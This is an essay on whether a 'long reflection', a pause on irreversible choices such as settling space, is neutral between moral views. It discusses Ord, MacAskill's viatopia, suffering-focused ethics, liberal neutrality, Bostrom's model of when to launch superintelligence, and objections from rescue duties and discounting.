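# Does pausing irreversible choices for moral reflection favour some moral views over others?

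## What a reflection-first plan proposes and what neutrality would require

The long reflection is a proposed future period in which humanity, having made itself safe from catastrophe, would work out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps. Its best-known advocates are the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. The idea grew up within longtermism, the view that whether a policy today is good or bad depends chiefly on its effect on the very distant future. If longtermists are right, a choice such as how to settle other galaxies matters enormously, and it seems rash to base it on whatever moral opinions prevail at the time.

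Advocates often present the proposal as one that people of any moral outlook could accept, since it commits humanity to none of them. Critics doubt this because waiting has drawbacks that may be worse for some views than for others, and because somebody has to do the reflecting. The dispute arises for any reflection-first plan, meaning one that defers irreversible choices until after more moral deliberation.

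### Safety, then reflection, then action

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes a three-phase strategy in which humanity first reaches existential security, then holds the long reflection, then sets about achieving its potential. A forum summary of part of the book, *what is existential security*, quotes the proposal at length. Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential through extinction, a collapse without recovery or a dystopia without escape. Existential security is a condition in which that risk "is low and stays low".

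A long reflection needs existential risk to stay far lower than a short one does. In Ord's example, if the risk stood at 1% per century forever, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If people instead cut the risk by a tenth each century (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. People have suggested reflections of five centuries, ten thousand years and a million years. At a steady 1% per century, humanity would have about a 95% chance of getting through the first, about 37% for the second, and practically none for the third.

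The suggested lengths of the pause differ widely. EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection* lists "centuries (or more)" from Ord, perhaps tens of thousands of years from the 2019 research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, and perhaps a million from MacAskill. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the interviews in which MacAskill gave his figures. In one he imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. He argued that humanity may be around for billions of years, so tens of thousands are like the few minutes a person might spend thinking before choosing a career. (If the future lasts one billion years and a life lasts eighty, 10,000 years is equivalent to about seven hours, which is still a tiny share of a life.) The comparison makes the pause look small beside the whole future, but a person who cares about what is lost during the pause has no reason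 to measure it that way.

A reflection-first plan would postpone decisions that are hard to reverse. The EA Forum Wiki mentions those about space colonisation, global governance and cognitive enhancement. People would not yet settle space on a large scale, set up world institutions that nobody could later dismantle, or permanently alter human nature. The common worry is lock-in, a state in which some values or institutions can no longer be changed in practice. Advocates fear it because a mistake that nobody can undo may do far more harm than a delay. MacAskill wanted "as little locked in as possible". Ord adopts much the same principle but notes that a permanent commitment to avoid existential catastrophe would itself be a form of lock-in. He suggests making that commitment very hard but not impossible to overturn, like a constitution.

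Most of life would carry on during the reflection Ord proposes, which he compares to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects ran for centuries. Before each bold step, humanity would need enough confidence in the broad shape of its aims, but it wouldn't need to have finished moral philosophy. In one of the interviews that MichaelA quotes, MacAskill supposed that humanity might have dealt with poverty and other especially bad problems of the present on the way to security. That supposition matters because a reflection that began in such a world would leave much less misery unaddressed. Ord also grants that some ethical questions may be more pressing even than existential security, and says that people should look for them at once. The original proposal therefore leaves room for urgent claims, though how much depends on who decides which claims qualify.

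The three phases overlap. The Global Priorities Institute's agenda described people reflecting with improved cognitive ability, but cognitive enhancement is also one of the things they are supposed to reflect on. The EA Forum Wiki records a more general form of this worry, that humanity may have to make irreversible decisions just to reach safety. Owen Cotton-Barratt, quoted in Aldred's *Long Reflection Reading List* (2024), doubts that reflection is a distinct phase at all. He thinks it could continue into the deep future, with people taking up new and perhaps local questions as they arise.

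### Viatopia

MacAskill has since proposed a broader idea, which he calls viatopia. In *Viatopia* (Forethought, January 2026), an essay about what society should aim for after superintelligent AI arrives, he defines it as a halfway state of society that is "on track for a near-best future" even if nobody in it yet knows what that future would be. The long reflection is one proposal for what viatopia might look like. His provisional list of ingredients includes material abundance, very low catastrophic risk, the preservation of many possible futures, and public deliberation in which better arguments tend to win.

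The long reflection is a period with a task, whereas viatopia is any condition of society with good enough prospects, however they came about. An annotated version of the essay, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, adds that with superintelligent help the reflection might not take long in calendar time, so MacAskill no longer builds a long wait into the idea. He also allows that one could read Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia" as a proposal for viatopia. In Nozick's scheme, many communities pursue different visions of the good life, rather than everyone debating a single question. People are free to leave, and no community may impose its vision on the rest.

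The essay's notes define a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", meaning an outcome at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. If that outcome has a value of 100, a society with a 60% chance of reaching it and a 40% chance of ending up with something worth nothing has an expected value of 60, so it qualifies.

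### Suffering-focused views and urgent views

Two families of moral views have the most obvious grounds for complaint about a pause, and writers easily run them together.

Suffering-focused views give top priority to preventing suffering, especially severe suffering. Knutsson and Vinding, who hold such views, stress that these views vary in degree and form. Some adherents consider only consequences, while others also recognise rights, duties or virtues. Some accept that happiness has positive value but give it lower priority.

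An urgent view is one on which much of what matters must be done soon, because the chance to do it will otherwise be lost for good. Such a view need not be about suffering. For example, someone who thinks that a state owes redress to living people it has wronged holds an urgent view, because those people can't receive it once they are dead.

The opposite combination is just as possible. Suppose a woman's overriding concern is s-risk, the risk of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed, and she expects that suffering to come from the careless settlement of space. Her view is suffering-focused, but a pause on settlement would hardly set back her aims and may be exactly what she wants. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, in the Global Priorities Institute's agenda, ask whether longtermists should care more about avoiding the worst futures than about securing the best ones. A person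 can answer yes without thinking that anything has to happen this century.

The word "urgent" causes some of the confusion. When Knutsson and Vinding call the relief of severe suffering urgent, they mainly mean that it is grave, as an emergency is, in a way that adding pleasure to an untroubled life is not. A grave matter need not have a deadline. Their own example, people suffering now from starvation or violent oppression, is both grave and time-sensitive, and in such cases a suffering-focused view also gives reason to act soon.

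MacAskill's threshold shows why suffering-focused views need separate attention even when there is no deadline. The society in the earlier example has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 100. If the other 40% is a future with a great deal of torment, a person who scores that future at −50 gets an expected value of 40, and for her the society falls short even though the chances are the same. The threshold is a bigger problem for anyone who thinks, as Knutsson and Vinding find plausible, that nothing has positive value for its own sake. If zero stands for a world with nothing bad in it, her best feasible outcome is worth at most zero. If it is worth −10, the threshold is half of that, −5, which no society can reach because it is higher than the best feasible outcome. MacAskill expects that some views will need a modified definition. For those that reject numerical value altogether, he suggests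 requiring a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. That version suits the suffering-focused critic much better, and it is arguably the one to use whenever the question is fairness between views.

### Two kinds of neutrality

Political philosophers have argued for decades about whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' conceptions of the good life. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten distinguishes the two kinds of neutrality most relevant here. A state breaches neutrality of justification when its fundamental reason for a policy involves a judgement about the worth of a particular conception. It breaches neutrality of effects when the policy makes one conception more or less successful than its rivals, relative to a suitable baseline, and the state does nothing to offset this. A reflection-first plan therefore has neutrality of justification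 if the reasons for it do not assume that one moral view is better than another. It has neutrality of effects if it does not change any view's prospects relative to the others.

A rule can have a completely neutral justification and still favour one side in its effects. Suppose a housing tribunal adjourns every case for six months so that the judges can study the file. The rule applies equally to landlords and tenants, and its purpose, better judgements, favours neither. But a tenant whose heating fails in November spends the winter in the cold, while her landlord loses nothing and may save the price of a boiler. The effects are unequal because only the tenant needed an answer soon.

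MacAskill's claims are mostly about justification. In 2018 he said that humanity should commit only to things that seem extremely good on "basically whatever moral view" might prove correct, and gave intelligence, empathy, knowledge and time as examples. In the viatopia essay he proposes "societal primary goods", by analogy with John Rawls's primary goods, such as health and freedom of thought, which Rawls held that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill does not claim that his proposal meets the full philosophical ideal of neutrality. He mentions liberal neutrality in a note, where he connects it with the rival policy of solving problems one by one.

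Rawls derived his principles of justice from an "original position", an imagined choice by people who do not know their own place in society or their own idea of the good. Thomas Nagel objected, as Patten recounts, that this starting point was not neutral, because it presupposed a liberal, individualistic view that the best thing to wish for is the freedom to follow one's own path. The same objection can be made to societal primary goods. Technological capability helps people reach most of the futures they might want, but someone who fears s-risks above all may see it mainly as a means of producing suffering on a vast scale.

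Neither kind of neutrality settles much by itself. Patten thinks neutrality of justification is too easy to satisfy. A government would satisfy it by establishing the majority's church purely to strengthen its own authority, with no opinion about whether the religion is true. Neutrality of effects is so hard to satisfy that almost nothing does. Even basic liberties fail, because they let people leave dull or unpopular ways of life that would otherwise keep more followers. So to show that a pause is unfair, a critic has to show that its effects are unequal, how large the inequality is, and why it should count. An advocate cannot rebut the charge of unfairness just by pointing to his impartial reasons.

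An advocate of reflection could also stop claiming neutrality, admit that the plan rests on a judgement that open-minded inquiry is good, and defend that judgement. He could follow Joseph Raz, a liberal who rejected the neutral state and thought that governments have a duty to promote the good of their subjects (Wall, *The legacy of Joseph Raz*).

Patten also takes from Raz a distinction between two ways a conception of the good can succeed, by winning adherents or by becoming easier to put into practice. A pause could harm a view in either way. What its holders wanted to save may disappear while people deliberate, leaving them less to achieve however many they are. The view may also lose supporters through the deliberation.

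### Compared with what?

Whether a pause favours a moral view can depend on what the pause is compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five moral views compete to settle how humanity uses space. The holders of one view have a 10% chance of getting their way if humanity decides now, 2% if it keeps drifting as it does today, and 5% after a pause. The pause halves their chances compared with deciding now, but more than doubles them compared with drifting. If each of the five views ought to have an equal chance, 20%, then all three options give them less than they should have.

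Some critics object that suffering and other urgent claims go unaddressed during a pause. This objection compares pausing with acting at once, as does the attempt to weigh the harm of delay against the harm of a mistake. The doubt about whether suffering-focused views would keep a say after the pause uses the same baseline, because it asks whether later influence is worth as much to the people who hold those views as what they could do now. The comparison is natural but easy to bias, because a critic may imagine the world acting at once on her own aims. Without a pause, whoever has power at the time will act, and they may do nothing for those aims.

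The objection that enforcing a pause favours stasis should be judged against drift, the present world in which many states, firms and communities change things without anyone's permission. The baseline also matters for the suffering objection. If the alternative to a pause is drift, much of the same suffering would happen either way, and critics can blame the pause only for the suffering that people would otherwise have prevented.

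People who worry about who takes part in the reflection, or about conditions that help some values to win, are comparing the pause with a baseline that gives every view an equal chance. This baseline sounds the fairest of the three but is the hardest to define. If one of the five views is split into two slightly different versions and each of the resulting six gets an equal chance, the two versions together have about a 33% chance, up from 20% for the single view. Weighting views by how many people hold them would favour whatever is popular when the pause begins, and weighting them by plausibility would require somebody to do part of the reflecting in advance.

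One objection is that moral reflection may have no answers to find. This objection concerns neutrality of justification, so it does not need a baseline. Anyone who recommends waiting to learn what is good assumes there is something to learn, and that assumption is incompatible with some moral outlooks.

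## The case for reflecting before irreversible choices

Ord and MacAskill's case for a long reflection comes down to four claims:

1. Past societies were confident about moral questions and badly wrong.
2. People today are probably badly wrong too.
3. Some of the choices ahead will be impossible to undo.
4. Waiting costs little beside the time at stake.

If all four claims are true, humanity should put those choices off until it has made a serious attempt to find its mistakes. None of the claims is about which moral view is correct, so the justification for waiting looks neutral.

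### Confident mistakes

In the interview *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), MacAskill's main example is Aristotle. Aristotle was brilliant, morally serious and ahead of his time on many questions, yet he defended slavery as necessary for some people to have good things in life. His intelligence and effort did not prevent this error. MacAskill says much the same of Kant, who thought that women had no place in civil society and ranked the races by moral worth.

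MacAskill also argues that such mistakes last because nothing alerts people to them. An engineer who miscalculates may see the bridge sag, but people can discover a moral error only by reflecting. People in a society where everyone agrees would feel equally sure whether they were right or wrong. He concludes that "we probably have mistakes similar to that".

This argument from track record is fairly good, since it would be odd if ours were the first generation to get everything right. It also doesn't require agreement about what today's mistakes are. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make this point in *Better Futures*, a 2025 series of essays that Brobin (2026) summarises one by one in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*. Anyone who believes that abortion is murder must see the more than 70 million abortions a year as a continuing catastrophe. A campaigner for abortion rights will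 disagree, but she may well think that an equally serious catastrophe is happening in factory farms.

MacAskill draws a second, less neutral lesson from the same history. He credits Bentham and Mill with early support for women's right to vote, compares their record with Kant's, and counts the result as evidence for classical utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about the greatest total happiness. He admits that Bentham and Mill both had bad views on colonialism. A Kantian can reject this inference and still accept that past societies made terrible mistakes, which is all the case for reflection needs. MacAskill himself put roughly even odds on consequentialism, the wider family of views that judge acts by their results, because so many other philosophers reject it.

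### Choices that nobody can take back

Aristotle's mistake about slavery could be corrected because slaveholders died, later generations thought differently, and no one had the means to make slavery permanent. If Athens had had such means, it might still have slaves. MacAskill argues in *Better Futures* that these safeguards against permanent mistakes could fail within the century. As Brobin reports the argument, rulers could build their values into AI systems that nobody can overthrow, or design their own citizens. Digital minds could keep the same values for millions of years. If a star system is easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles it first may hold it indefinitely.

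Settling other star systems is the clearest case. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in February 2026, MacAskill said that the first serious attempt may be hard to reverse, because people who set out later might never overtake those who left earlier. Although he isn't certain of this, he suggests that nobody should settle beyond the solar system before 2100. He calls this kind of rule "lock-out", a firm commitment meant to keep other decisions open. His model is the United States Constitution, which fixed a procedure for making and changing laws but left most of the laws to later generations.

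Earlier writing on existential risk focused on extinction, but in the newer essays MacAskill argues that humanity could lose more by surviving with the wrong values. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving but would then achieve only 10% of the value it could. Making survival certain would add 2% of the value of the best feasible outcome (20% × 10%). Making the future as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would add 72% (80% × 90%), or 36 times as much.

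These figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured the 10%, and the case for waiting depends heavily on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse defend a low figure partly by supposing that the value of a future is the product of many factors, such as how many people exist, what their wellbeing consists of and how they treat digital beings. If ten such factors each reach 90% of their ideal level, the product is only about 35%. A reader who thinks value works more like a sum, so that ten scores of 90% average 90%, has much less reason to worry about small shortfalls, and so less reason to wait.

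### What waiting costs

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord notes that the Earth will remain habitable for roughly another billion years, and that descendants who moved to other stars could last at least a thousand times longer. Delay still means losing access to some galaxies, because the universe is expanding and carrying them out of reach. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) estimates this loss at about one part in five billion each year.

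A pause of 10,000 years would lose 10,000 divided by five billion, or 0.0002%. A pause of a million years would lose 0.02%. A ban on settlement until 2100 would lose about one part in 68 million.

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, should care far more about safety than speed, even though each second of delay in settling space means forgoing an enormous number of happy lives. Reducing existential risk should be her "priority number one, two, three and four", as quoted in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*. He calculated that lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, since one per cent of a future lasting a billion years is 10 million years. This treats each year of delay as one year lost from the total, and assumes that civilisation would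 reach its full size quickly by comparison.

On Ord's estimate, humanity would need about 50 million years to lose one per cent of the galaxies within reach. He and Bostrom count different things, years of civilisation and galaxies, but either way a pause of 10,000 years looks tiny. A total utilitarian should accept it if she expects reflection to improve the future by more than two parts in a million, other things being equal. (The general rule for when to wait has to allow for the chance that nobody acts on what reflection teaches.)

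Waiting may also add to the risk of extinction. On the same scale, a total added risk of one in 500,000 over the 10,000 years would be as great a loss as all the lost galaxies. So waiting loses little only once humanity has reached existential security, which makes Ord's order of phases essential to the argument.

Forethought, the research group where MacAskill works, has since moved away from Bostrom's ranking. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that even for people who put the far future first, many projects rival reducing existential risk in expected value. That helps the case for reflection, because preventing a premature and permanent choice of values could be one of those projects.

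### Goods for a society that has not chosen its aims

A society that is holding back its largest choices still needs something to work towards. MacAskill's answer is his societal primary goods, which extend Rawls's idea from one person to a whole society. The society could build up whatever would help it later and leave the choice of destination open. He compares it to a teenager who gets a good education before she knows what career she wants. Forethought published his list, which he calls provisional:

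- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to coordinate, so as to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to reap gains from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

It is hard to think of a moral view that gains from wasteful wars. The first two items are more doubtful.

Material abundance is useful for most aims, but it can undermine some. Imagine a religious community whose members believe that people should live simply and depend on one another. Families bring in each other's harvests because none of them can afford a machine. Once everyone can afford one, the custom dies out, though nobody has forbidden it. A member with more money than she wants can give it away, so Rawls's primary goods do her little harm. But neither she nor her neighbours can opt out of living in a rich society, where people no longer need each other's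 help with the harvest.

Technological capability raises a different difficulty, because its effects depend on who controls it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new technology has a 90% chance of relieving 10 units of suffering and a 10% chance of falling to people who use it to create 1,000. Someone who counts only suffering expects it to relieve 9 units and create 100, so she would rather do without it. Someone who also counts happiness may expect thousands of units of joy from the same technology and welcome it. The analogy with Rawls fails here because a person decides how to use her own intelligence, whereas a society contains many people with conflicting aims, and whoever controls the technology decides how to use it.

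MacAskill partly answers this by listing, alongside the five goods, conditions that would help a society steer. These include decision-making that lets people realise what they value and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn it. Technological capability is much less frightening under those conditions. MacAskill can still claim that these goods help most views, provided that people who hold those views will have some say in how society uses the goods. That claim is useful, but much weaker than saying the goods help "whatever futures people are aiming towards".

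### Why suffering-focused views might welcome a pause

Advocates can make a more direct argument to people who care most about suffering. A society that settles space in a hurry may take its cruelties along, and lock-in would make them permanent. Even *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, an essay that dismisses the proposal as impossible and pointless, grants that a long reflection would try to reduce s-risks by making people think about the societies their choices would create. Its example of a society to avoid is a galactic oligarchy of slave-owners.

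People who hold these views also lose less from the pause in one respect. Ord's 0.0002% refers to empty galaxies drifting out of reach, which is a loss to people who want them full of happy lives but not to someone who gives no weight to creating happiness. She does lose the chance to relieve suffering that goes on during the pause, which Ord's figure leaves out.

*Better Futures* gives another reason to reflect first. As Brobin summarises it, oppressed minorities have often improved their own position through protest and persuasion, but animals can't do this and digital minds may not be able to either. If much moral progress happens this way, mistakes about animals and digital minds are likely to last longest. Someone worried about either group has reason to want more time before humanity spreads its present habits across the galaxy, but only if somebody uses that time to think about animals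 and digital minds.

Lukas Gloor, who writes about priorities for views centred on preventing bad outcomes, sets out the most ambitious version of the argument in a passage that MichaelA reproduces, but calls it naive. The argument is that people who survive to reflect will be wiser than we are, and if they conclude that suffering matters most, they can leave space alone or settle it with great care. Someone concerned about suffering would therefore lose almost nothing by helping humanity survive and letting its descendants decide. Gloor thinks the worst futures mostly come about when events pass a point of no return before compassionate people are in control, and that a world of careful philosophers has already escaped most of that danger. His objection counts heavily against working for survival alone and trusting that a pause will follow, but it does not weaken the reason to prefer a real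 pause to a rush into space.

### Time and addition

The claim that waiting costs little depends on two beliefs about value, and many people hold neither.

One assumption is that most of what matters lies in the far future and matters no less for being far off. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley write in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that the moral importance of what happens "does not depend on when it happens". A reviewer of *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books found Ord's case for caring about the long-term future incomplete. Even a slight preference for the present changes the result. If people discount value by 0.1 per cent a year, anything that happens after a 10,000-year pause counts for about 1/22,000 of what it would count for today.

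MacAskill's 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours shows how much depends on this belief. He said that avoiding a permanently bad future matters more than quickly getting the near-term benefits of advanced AI, even though the problems he had in mind included roughly 100 million deaths a year by his estimate. That ranking is easy to defend if trillions of future lives count as much as present ones, but much harder to defend to someone who thinks that people owe most to those already alive.

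The other belief is that value adds up, so that twice as many good lives are twice as good and a vast future outweighs everything before it. MacAskill himself has been developing an alternative, the "saturation view", on which further lives of a kind that already exists add less and less value (Wiblin 2026, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*). On such a view, losing a few galaxies matters even less than Ord's figure suggests, but gaining the rest is worth less too, and the present is no longer negligible by comparison. The view also limits how much additional suffering of a familiar kind can matter, however many beings endure it. Wiblin lists this as the view's main drawback, and it would weaken the reason advocates give suffering-focused people to welcome a pause.

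## The objection from suffering and urgent claims during the delay

Ord measures the loss from a pause in galaxies, and Bostrom measures it in years of civilisation. Neither measure includes what happens to the people and animals who are alive while humanity deliberates. Suppose a woman dies in great pain in the third century of the reflection because humanity put off a treatment that would have saved her. If humanity makes an excellent decision about how to settle space two hundred years later, trillions of people may live joyful lives as a result, but she will not benefit.

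Philosophers who stress the separateness of persons think that a gain to one person cannot simply make up for a loss to another, because nobody experiences the total. Knutsson and Vinding (2024), in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, describe a strict rule of this kind that Ohlsson proposed in 1979: it is never acceptable to benefit people whose lives are already acceptable if this means someone else's death, unbearable suffering or degradation. A pause would break this rule if it turned a good future into a near-best one while people died whom humanity could have saved. It is much less clear that a pause would break the rule if it prevented unbearable suffering later.

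Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, finds the same protest in Alexander Herzen, a Russian radical who wrote an "obituary" for the revolutions of 1848. Herzen asked whether anyone wished to condemn the living to be "caryatids supporting a floor for others some day to dance on" (caryatids are columns carved as women). He thought an infinitely remote goal was a deception, and people who work should at least get a wage or enjoy the work. Stocker applies this to MacAskill's 10,000 years, during which some 500 generations would have to make sacrifices for people further from them than we are from the builders of the pyramids.

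Herzen objected to toil, but most people in a pause would not be toiling for anyone. They would lead ordinary lives, perhaps very comfortable ones. His protest applies much better to the woman with the untreated disease than to her healthy neighbours, so its strength depends partly on how many people would be in her position.

### How much suffering a pause would prolong

Bostrom (2026) estimates in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die each day of disease, ageing and other misfortunes. At that rate, about 62 million people would die in a year, well below MacAskill's rough figure of 100 million, and 6.2 billion would die in a century.

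The numbers for animals are larger and much less exact. Knutsson and Vinding write that billions suffer severely in factory farms and slaughterhouses, and many more in the wild. If billions pass through the farms each year, hundreds of billions will over a century. Any total for wild animals depends mostly on whether insects can suffer, so multiplying it by a hundred would make it seem more precise than it is.

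A pause would prolong only part of this. Doctors would still treat patients and biologists would still look for cures, so most deaths from infections, accidents and violence would be no more common than without a pause. Deaths from ageing are harder to classify. Stocker points out that a long reflection would have to consider changes such as a large extension of the human lifespan. If humanity delayed life-extending treatment for that reason, the pause would be responsible for the deaths of everyone the treatment would have kept alive, which over a century could be most of the 6.2 billion. If humanity allowed the treatment, the pause would be responsible for very few of those deaths.

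A society could end factory farming during the pause. However, the pause would delay some help for wild animals. Vaccinating foxes is easy to stop, but a cautious society would defer a project to alter a species' genes so that fewer of its young starve, because the change would be permanent. Someone who thinks that wild animals suffer more than all others combined therefore has a real objection to the pause, though she also has reason to fear a permanent change that turns out badly.

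### People who are already alive

On a person-affecting view, as Bostrom uses the term, only the interests of existing people count. His 2003 argument, addressed to total utilitarians, strongly favoured safety over speed. In the 2026 working paper, he asks what would be best for people now alive and reaches a very different answer.

The paper is about when to launch superintelligent AI, which he hopes would cure disease and reverse ageing. He begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. An average person today has about 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching now therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that the launch kills everybody. This is true when x is below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years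 of life, the limit falls to 33%.

The 97% figure is based on average years of life, and few people would treat it as good advice. A 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, but someone who took that bet would almost certainly die at once. Bostrom notes that most people would refuse even a coin flip between dying and doubling their remaining years.

He then lets people wait while researchers make the technology safer. In the basic version, each person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying in any year before the launch (m₀) and a 1 in 1,400 chance afterwards (m₁). The risk of catastrophe starts at p and falls at a steady rate r. Waiting pays roughly as long as another year removes more of that risk than it adds in ordinary deaths. The best waiting time is

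(1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the best wait is 9.4 years. The results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years |
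| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are short when progress is very fast, because the danger soon passes. Unless the starting risk is very high, they are also short when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Most waits are far shorter than the centuries that even the briefest version of the long reflection would take. At a constant 1 in 40 risk of dying each year, fewer than one in 250,000 of the people alive at the start would survive a 500-year pause.

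Waiting for moral reflection is even worse for existing people than the wait for safety that Bostrom models. A safer launch might save their lives, but a wiser decision about how to settle distant galaxies would benefit people who do not exist yet, so it hardly counts on this view. Existing people would bear the harms of the delay and gain almost nothing from what humanity learned.

A delay would be worse for some people than for others. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer a shorter delay, since they have less to lose and may not live to see the end of a longer one. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore makes the best delay shorter. He rejects the opposing view that about seventy years is a full life and further years add little, which would favour the young and justify longer delays. He does so partly because a study of hospital patients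 over 80 found that more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

The calculation changes if treatments for ageing arrive first. In Bostrom's example, age-related decline falls by 90% within five years. People could then wait 50 years with less risk than waiting ten years carries today. If life expectancy were already 1,400 years, about 70% of people would survive a pause of 500 years, but almost none would survive one of 10,000 years.

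Bostrom leaves future generations to later work and says that his results do not by themselves support any policy. But they show that a long pause can do very badly on a view many people find natural.

Delaying a large technological change would alter who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations the population would consist of different people. Someone born in the fourth century of the pause can't easily say that it made them worse off, because without it they would probably never have existed. Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* illustrates this non-identity problem with a woman called Hiroko. If she conceives now, her child will be blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who can see. Mogensen thinks it would be better for her to wait but finds it plausible that she has no duty to. If he is right, humanity doesn't owe it to people born late in a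 pause to hurry, or to people who live after a better decision to wait. Person-affecting complaints about the delay therefore mostly concern its first hundred years or so.

### Rescue and adding up

Duties of rescue don't weaken in this way. A drowning person has a claim to help from people nearby, however she came to exist, and each generation in a pause would have its own emergencies.

Longtermists have a general reply to such claims, which Mogensen calls the Stakes Principle. On this principle, when enough value is at stake, duties and rights become insignificant by comparison, and people should do whatever is best. Mogensen tests this with an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would mean interrupting a World Cup match that has an hour left. Many people think that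 one should save Jones no matter how many viewers are watching, even though their combined enjoyment could be worth more than his relief. If they are right, the Stakes Principle is false. Mogensen adds that the principle is also false if saving Jones is always permissible, even if it isn't required.

The comparison with a pause is imperfect, because a better decision may spare people slavery or torture, which are much worse than missing a match. A defender of rescue could answer that each of these people has only a tiny chance of such a benefit, while the person in front of us will certainly die without help. Mogensen doesn't accept this as a general rule, because it would mean saving one dying patient rather than vaccinating a whole population, even if the vaccine would save billions. He calls that kind of absolute priority "extremely implausible".

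In *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, Curran (2022) defends a related objection. She considers views on which people's claims compete one against one, or on which a claim counts against a much stronger one only if it is strong enough itself. In her example, a philanthropist can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of 100 million people. The research saves 50 lives on average. But each patient has a claim to nearly her whole life, while each person the research would help has a claim to only half a millionth of a life.

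Curran thinks most attempts to improve the far future look like the research, because we cannot shape distant events with much certainty. She also considers comparing claims by looking at whoever would turn out to be worst off, instead of at each person's prospects beforehand. She argues that this doesn't help, since one should discount that person's claim according to how little the intervention changes the chance of the harm.

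Curran's objection is powerful if a pause would make a good future only very slightly more likely, but weaker if the pause would help a lot. Suppose a rushed decision gives each future person a 40% chance of being born into slavery, and reflection would cut that to 20%. Setting non-identity aside, each of them has a claim a fifth as strong as a claim against certain slavery, which is not trivial compared with a claim to be saved from death. Advocates of reflection think irreversible choices are the rare cases in which people today can predictably influence the far future. Whether her objection defeats their plan depends largely on whether they are right.

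Refusing to add up suffering across individuals can even count in favour of a pause. Richard Ryder, whom Knutsson and Vinding discuss, holds that the number of sufferers makes no difference and that the worst-off individual always comes first. On his view, if careless expansion could produce agony worse than any that exists today, preventing that agony would take priority over relieving all the milder suffering that continues during the pause.

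### Less weight for distant people

The simplest way to put the present first is to give later benefits less weight just because they are later. Riedener's *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* shows how drastic this is. If goods lose 0.01% of their importance each year, our interests count more than 10⁴³ times as much as those of people a million years away. At the same rate, if every year contained an equal amount of wellbeing, a pause lasting the first 10,000 years would take up about 63% of all the value there is to care about.

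Riedener rejects this kind of discounting. He imagines that the universe freezes tonight for a thousand years without anyone noticing. You would have just as much reason to buy your partner a present for their birthday "tomorrow", so time alone can't be what matters.

He offers two other reasons to care less about people in the very distant future. The first is that their friendships, projects and art will probably be so unlike ours that we can't really appreciate them. Acting as though we did would be inauthentic, like a Zen teacher praising meditation to her students while privately finding it tedious. He also thinks that helping distant people so indirectly adds less meaning to our lives than helping people now. We may have no idea what people will enjoy in a million years, but we would surely recognise their agony, so the first reason gives much weaker support for neglecting s-risks than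 for neglecting future happiness.

Riedener uses "contemporaries" to mean people living within the next couple of hundred years. Someone who agrees with him could accept a pause of a few decades for the sake of people born soon after it. She would object to the early harms of a 10,000-year pause, but she would have no special concern for people living in the middle of it, because they are as remote from her as many of the people who live after it.

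Discounting doesn't always favour haste, either. Bostrom considers a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year. Without discounting, launching at once is best. If people discount future years of life by 3% a year, the best wait is 29 years, because discounting makes a very long life worth less but leaves dying soon almost as bad. If, with the same discounting, life after the launch would be twice as good, launching at once is again best. Someone who puts the near future first may be impatient for relief or reluctant to risk what she has.

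### The effort of bringing a pause about

Magnus Vinding, in *Research vs. non-research work to improve the world*, objects instead to efforts to bring about a long reflection. He doubts that one will ever happen, because civilisation tends to develop according to its immediate interests. Pursuing it also takes resources away from problems that may be more important and more urgent, such as avoiding the worst possible futures.

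If a campaign for a pause has one chance in a thousand of succeeding, the pause would have to do a thousand times as much good as a rival project that is certain to work. Nobody knows the real odds. Vinding's argument counts against campaigning for a pause but leaves open whether a pause would be good, so someone could accept the argument and still welcome a pause that other people achieved.

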